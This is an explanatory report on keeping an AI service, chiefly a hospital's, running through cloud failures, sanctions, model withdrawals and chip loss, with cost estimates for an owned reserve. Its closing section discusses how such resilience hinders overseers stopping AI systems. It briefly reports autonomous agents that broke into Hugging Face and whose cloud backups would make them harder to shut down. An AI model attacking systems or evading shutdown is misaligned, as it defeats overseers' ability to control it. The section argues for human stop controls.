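| Cloud provider fails or leaves | Stops at once | Until the software licence ends, often within a year | Unaffected |
| Developer withdraws the model | Stops at once if the model is closed; unaffected if the hospital runs an open one | Until the licence ends if the model is closed | Unaffected |
| Chipmaker stops supplying | Years, while the provider has parts | A few years, with fewer working chips each year | A few years, with fewer working chips each year |
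| Power fails | Usually a day or more on the provider's generators | As long as the hospital's own generators can carry the load | As long as the hospital's own generators can carry the load |
| Foreign state orders a stop | At once, if it has power over the provider | Until the licence ends | Years |
| Hospital's own state orders a stop | At once | As soon as officials reach the hospital | As soon as officials reach the hospital |

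Owning hardware helps most when a supplier or foreign government cuts off access. It can make power cuts worse, because a large cloud company usually has better generators than a hospital's server room.

### Copies of weights and data

The first and cheapest preparation is to save a copy of the model. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can copy in about 20 minutes. The hospital also needs copies of its records, prompts and settings, any adapters it has trained, and the test cases it uses to check answers. If it calls a closed model, it can save all of these but not the model.

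The location of the copies matters as much as having them. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire in one should leave the others running. In early March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reported that two of the three Emirati zones were badly impaired. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

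On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, as Markovic reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). After the first zone failed, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to leave, and most did so before April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. These are AWS's own statements, and they do not include the number of customers who lost data.

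Organisations that own their hardware can also fail to keep backups. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed a storage system that held about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, and the government had no backup. A backup can also be unusable if the lost provider held the encryption keys, or if one suspended account controlled both the original and the backup.

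### Software that can move

The hospital can restart elsewhere only if the software around the model also runs there. Many applications depend on their provider's own services for logging in, storing files and starting servers.

An ordinary outage can expose this dependence. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Virginia region deleted the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS restored the database in about three hours, but the knock-on faults took roughly 15 hours to clear. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers struggled to start new ones for much of that time, so recovery plans that began with starting more servers in Virginia were unreliable.

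AWS also sells Outposts, racks that sit in a customer's building but are managed from the cloud. Programs on an Outpost keep running if the connection breaks, according to AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes*. However, many of them authenticate with temporary credentials that the cloud issues. According to another AWS guide, these expire and can't be replaced until the connection returns. An installation that passes a one-hour disconnection test can therefore still fail overnight.

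Specialised chips can also tie a customer to one provider. Microsoft's software for running AI models on customers' premises works with Nvidia and AMD chips, but Microsoft has no plans to support its own Maia chip there, according to ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials*. A hospital that tunes its software for Maia, Trainium or TPUs will struggle to find the same chip outside its provider's data centres. It is safer to use serving software that runs on several makers' chips, such as the open-source vLLM, and to test it on at least two of them.

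Rewriting software after a supplier withdraws is expensive. The best-known estimate comes from the think tank ECIPE, which put the cost of the EU's proposed rules on sovereign clouds at €115 billion over ten years, about six times the European Commission's upper estimate, and attributed 69% of the impact to rewriting software. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* notes that a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google funded the research. That is a reason to doubt the total, but it is plausible that the software would cost more to move than the data.

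### A second provider

A second provider protects the hospital from one company's outage or decision only if the two don't share a weakness. They should use different power grids and, ideally, answer to different governments. Buying the same closed model through two clouds adds little protection, since Fable disappeared from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026.

Capacity is the usual weak point, because when a provider fails, its customers all look for machines at once and there may be few to spare. After AWS's September announcement, the head of an AWS partner company told Haranas (2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*) that people don't realise "how scarce the compute capacity" is. The hospital can count on having machines in an emergency only if it reserves and pays for them all year.

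Sanctions can cut off both providers at once. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers and Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia. Dell and Nvidia closed their Russian operations later that year. Many existing cloud customers kept their service for another two years. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business-management software to Russian companies, and Microsoft's Russian customers then learned they would lose dozens of its cloud products in March 2024.

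Russian organisations with their own servers could keep using them, but without official repairs or support. Moscow legalised imports that manufacturers had not approved, and owners got some new machines through middlemen. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,100 of Dell's advanced AI servers to Russia. Cloud customers had to move. They had a long warning because of how the sanctions developed, but others can't count on one, and the Indian refiner Nayara got no warning.

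### Machines on site

The hospital can keep its own machines for work that can't stop. The large cloud companies now sell disconnected versions of their services, including AI models, for such sites.

Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises, running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Sambi's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). One version is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, and Google can't reach it or shut it down remotely. Its customers include the German armed forces and a NATO agency, according to Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*.

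Google has no remote connection to an air-gapped system, but it keeps some control through the contract. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* limit the licence to the length of the subscription, after which the customer must stop using the software and delete every copy. Customers that run the system themselves must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. Google can stop maintaining any of the software with a year's notice, and it can immediately end a customer's right to use its models if the customer breaks the rules on protecting them. A hospital could ignore these terms in an emergency, but it would then be running unlicensed software without support.

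Microsoft's on-site product, Azure Local, normally has to contact Microsoft's cloud every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones, according to the *Azure Local FAQ*. A fully disconnected version has been on general sale since February 2026. *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* lists its requirements, which include Microsoft's approval, an Azure subscription and, after a free trial, an annual term.

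Microsoft required a "validated business need" without defining it, and customers could fall no more than six months behind the current release (DeMichillie 2025, *Azure Local*). Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, still found the requirements burdensome in July and recommended the product only to customers already committed to Azure Local. Microsoft also limits large AI models on these systems to "qualified customers" (Phillips 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*).

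Some suppliers build licence enforcement into their software. Microsoft has long sold smaller AI services as packages that run offline, each of which needs a licence file with an expiry date. After that date, the file is no longer valid for running the package, as a Microsoft employee explained in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?* (2024). Anyone buying a disconnected system should ask what happens the day after the licence ends, then check by setting a test machine's clock forward.

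An open-weight model and open-source software remove the licence problem, but the owner still needs working hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs or GPU memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the permanent failure rate was probably lower. At 9% a year, an owner with 64 chips and no replacements would have about 58 left after one year and 48 after three. If it can move working chips between servers, those 48 would fill six of its original eight servers. Fans, power supplies and network cards fail too, and a $500,000 server can be unusable until a $500 part is replaced.

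An isolated site also has to bring in security updates by hand. Isolation keeps most attackers out, but staff still carry files in, and a site that skips updates for a year is left with a year's worth of published flaws unfixed. Staff are the scarcest resource. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness, and a hospital that has used a cloud service for years may have nobody left who can rebuild a server.

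### Rehearsing the switch

An untested plan usually fails on something small, such as an expired certificate. In a useful rehearsal, staff disconnect from the supplier completely and stay disconnected until the temporary credentials expire.

Amazon has publicly tested this at a large scale. Its European Sovereign Cloud, which EU residents operate, opened in Brandenburg in January 2026. Germany's cybersecurity agency had not yet tested whether it could work while disconnected, heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud* reported then. On 24 October AWS cut it off from the company's global network for several hours. ETN's *AWS todisti* reports AWS's account that traffic went over the public internet and customers' applications ran normally. The test is good evidence that the service survives a broken link, but a few hours could not show how it would cope with months without new software or spare parts,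 or with a US government order to its parent company.

The hospital's rehearsal should also test the substitute model, because Kimi or Ergo will respond differently to prompts that staff wrote for Claude. Doctors should use the substitute for a week and compare its summaries with the test cases. If switching could take six months, as at DoorDash, staff should do most of the work before an emergency.

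### European clouds and public machines

European governments are buying similar protection on a larger scale, mostly from American companies. According to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*, the company designed its European cloud to run indefinitely without contact with the rest of the world, and authorised staff in the EU can use a replica of the source code in exceptional cases. But AWS's global teams still develop the services, according to AWS's *Design approach*. The European staff could probably keep the current version running for some time, but whether they could maintain and extend it for years is untested.

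Google's French offering has a more independent operator, S3NS, a French company that works with the defence group Thales. According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, the service can run for up to 12 months if its connection to Google breaks. S3NS can also block Google's updates in exceptional circumstances, which protects the service from a harmful update but cuts it off from security fixes.

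The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 that would sort services for public bodies into four levels. The lowest requires data to stay in European data centres, the second rules out remote shut-off by non-EU states, and the third requires European ownership and control. According to digital-magazin.de's *Cloud*, the Commission expects 70% of government data to need only the lowest level, so most of it could still be held on a service that a foreign government can switch off. Parliament's two lead negotiators published a draft report in November and warned of "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text.

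Some European machines are publicly owned. EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and participating countries, pays for supercomputers and for "AI factories" that give researchers and small companies time on them. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which give it roughly a twentieth of the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Users apply for a fixed amount of time, which suits training and research better than a hospital service that must run around the clock. The Commission wants much larger public-private sites, called AI gigafactories, and on 30 July 2026 it opened a call that is meant to raise €20 billion.

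All of these still need foreign chips. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). EuroHPC's LUMI machine in Finland uses AMD chips, so Europe would keep some supply if only Nvidia withdrew, but an American export order would cover both companies. Chips already installed would keep working, so European governments, like any other owner, can count on a few years of declining capacity.

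### What a reserve costs

Suppose an organisation wants 64 chips in reserve and can rent them for $5 an hour each:

64 chips × $5 × 24 hours × 365 days × 3 years = $8.4 million

For comparison, suppose it buys eight servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Each server draws about 14 kilowatts, for a total of about 112. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, or $30,000 per kilowatt, the computing hardware would cost about $3.4 million. A small buyer pays more than Amazon does and needs spares, so the table adds a third. It also assumes electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, 30% extra power for cooling, space at $150 a month per kilowatt, and three more engineers than a tenant would need, at $250,000 a year each.

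| Three-year cost | 64 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, network and spares | $4.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Power | $0.46 million | $0.11 million |
| Space | $0.6 million | $0.15 million |
| Engineers | $2.25 million | $2.25 million |
| **Total if owned** | **$7.8 million** | **$3.6 million** |
| **Total if rented** | **$8.4 million** | **$2.1 million** |

At 64 chips it is unclear whether renting or owning is cheaper, because a $1 change in the hourly rent per chip changes the total by $1.7 million. At 16 chips renting is clearly cheaper, since an owner needs almost as many engineers for two servers as for eight. The owner may be able to sell the chips after three years, which the table leaves out, but must pay most of the cost upfront.

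Sixty-four chips can run any open model mentioned so far. Eight B300s together have 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for one compressed copy of Kimi K3, so the reserve could run eight copies. Amazon's compressed Ergo needs at least four chips, so the reserve could run up to 16 copies of it. Sixty-four older H100s would have 5.1 terabytes and hold two copies of K3 comfortably.

If each server produced 5,000 tokens a second, eight could generate 1,000 replies at once at 40 tokens a second each. Real speeds vary several-fold with the model and the length of the documents, but this is far more than a hospital group needs for summaries. It could manage with two servers, one running and one spare. In the table, owning those two costs about $1.5 million more than renting them, but no provider can take them back. A hospital that already employs server staff would pay less.

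An idle reserve is a poor use of that money. If the hospital runs routine work on it every day, such as coding old records, staff learn how it works and find faults early. In an emergency they can stop the routine work.

### Harder for suppliers to stop, and for overseers

Each of these preparations also makes a system harder to stop when it should be stopped. The letter that withdrew Fable in June would not have stopped copies on air-gapped machines, and a foreign customer might have ignored it. Anthropic could add its new safety filter to every copy of Fable centrally, but a disconnected copy would keep the flaw until someone physically brought in an update.

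Software that automatically moves work to a second provider whenever the first stops responding treats a power cut the same way as an account closure. If the first provider closed the account because the system was attacking someone, the software will restart the attack on the second provider's machines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly in a public cloud, and a well-designed backup would have made them harder to shut down.

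An overseer might not know that a reserve exists. Sixty-four B300s are less than a quarter of the BIS limit on remote access, and they would need more than five years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The laws on training reasonably exempt them because they can't produce a frontier model, but they can run a very capable open model with its safeguards removed.

The objection has limited force for most organisations. Officials know where a hospital is, and its own government can send an inspector or a court order, so they are delayed by hours or days but keep their authority. Only the foreign government loses real power. The hospital wanted that outcome, and after the June order against Fable, a hospital in an allied country has good reason to want it.

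The objection is much stronger for the developers of the most capable models and for anyone running large numbers of autonomous agents. A few hours can matter in those cases, as they did in July 2026. These operators could still have a second site, but they should keep a list of every copy and every place that can run one, and give a named person the means to stop all the copies. They should also require a human decision before work moves after a deliberate shutdown. A hospital or a bank could still survive an outage under these rules, because a person can approve an ordinary switch in minutes.
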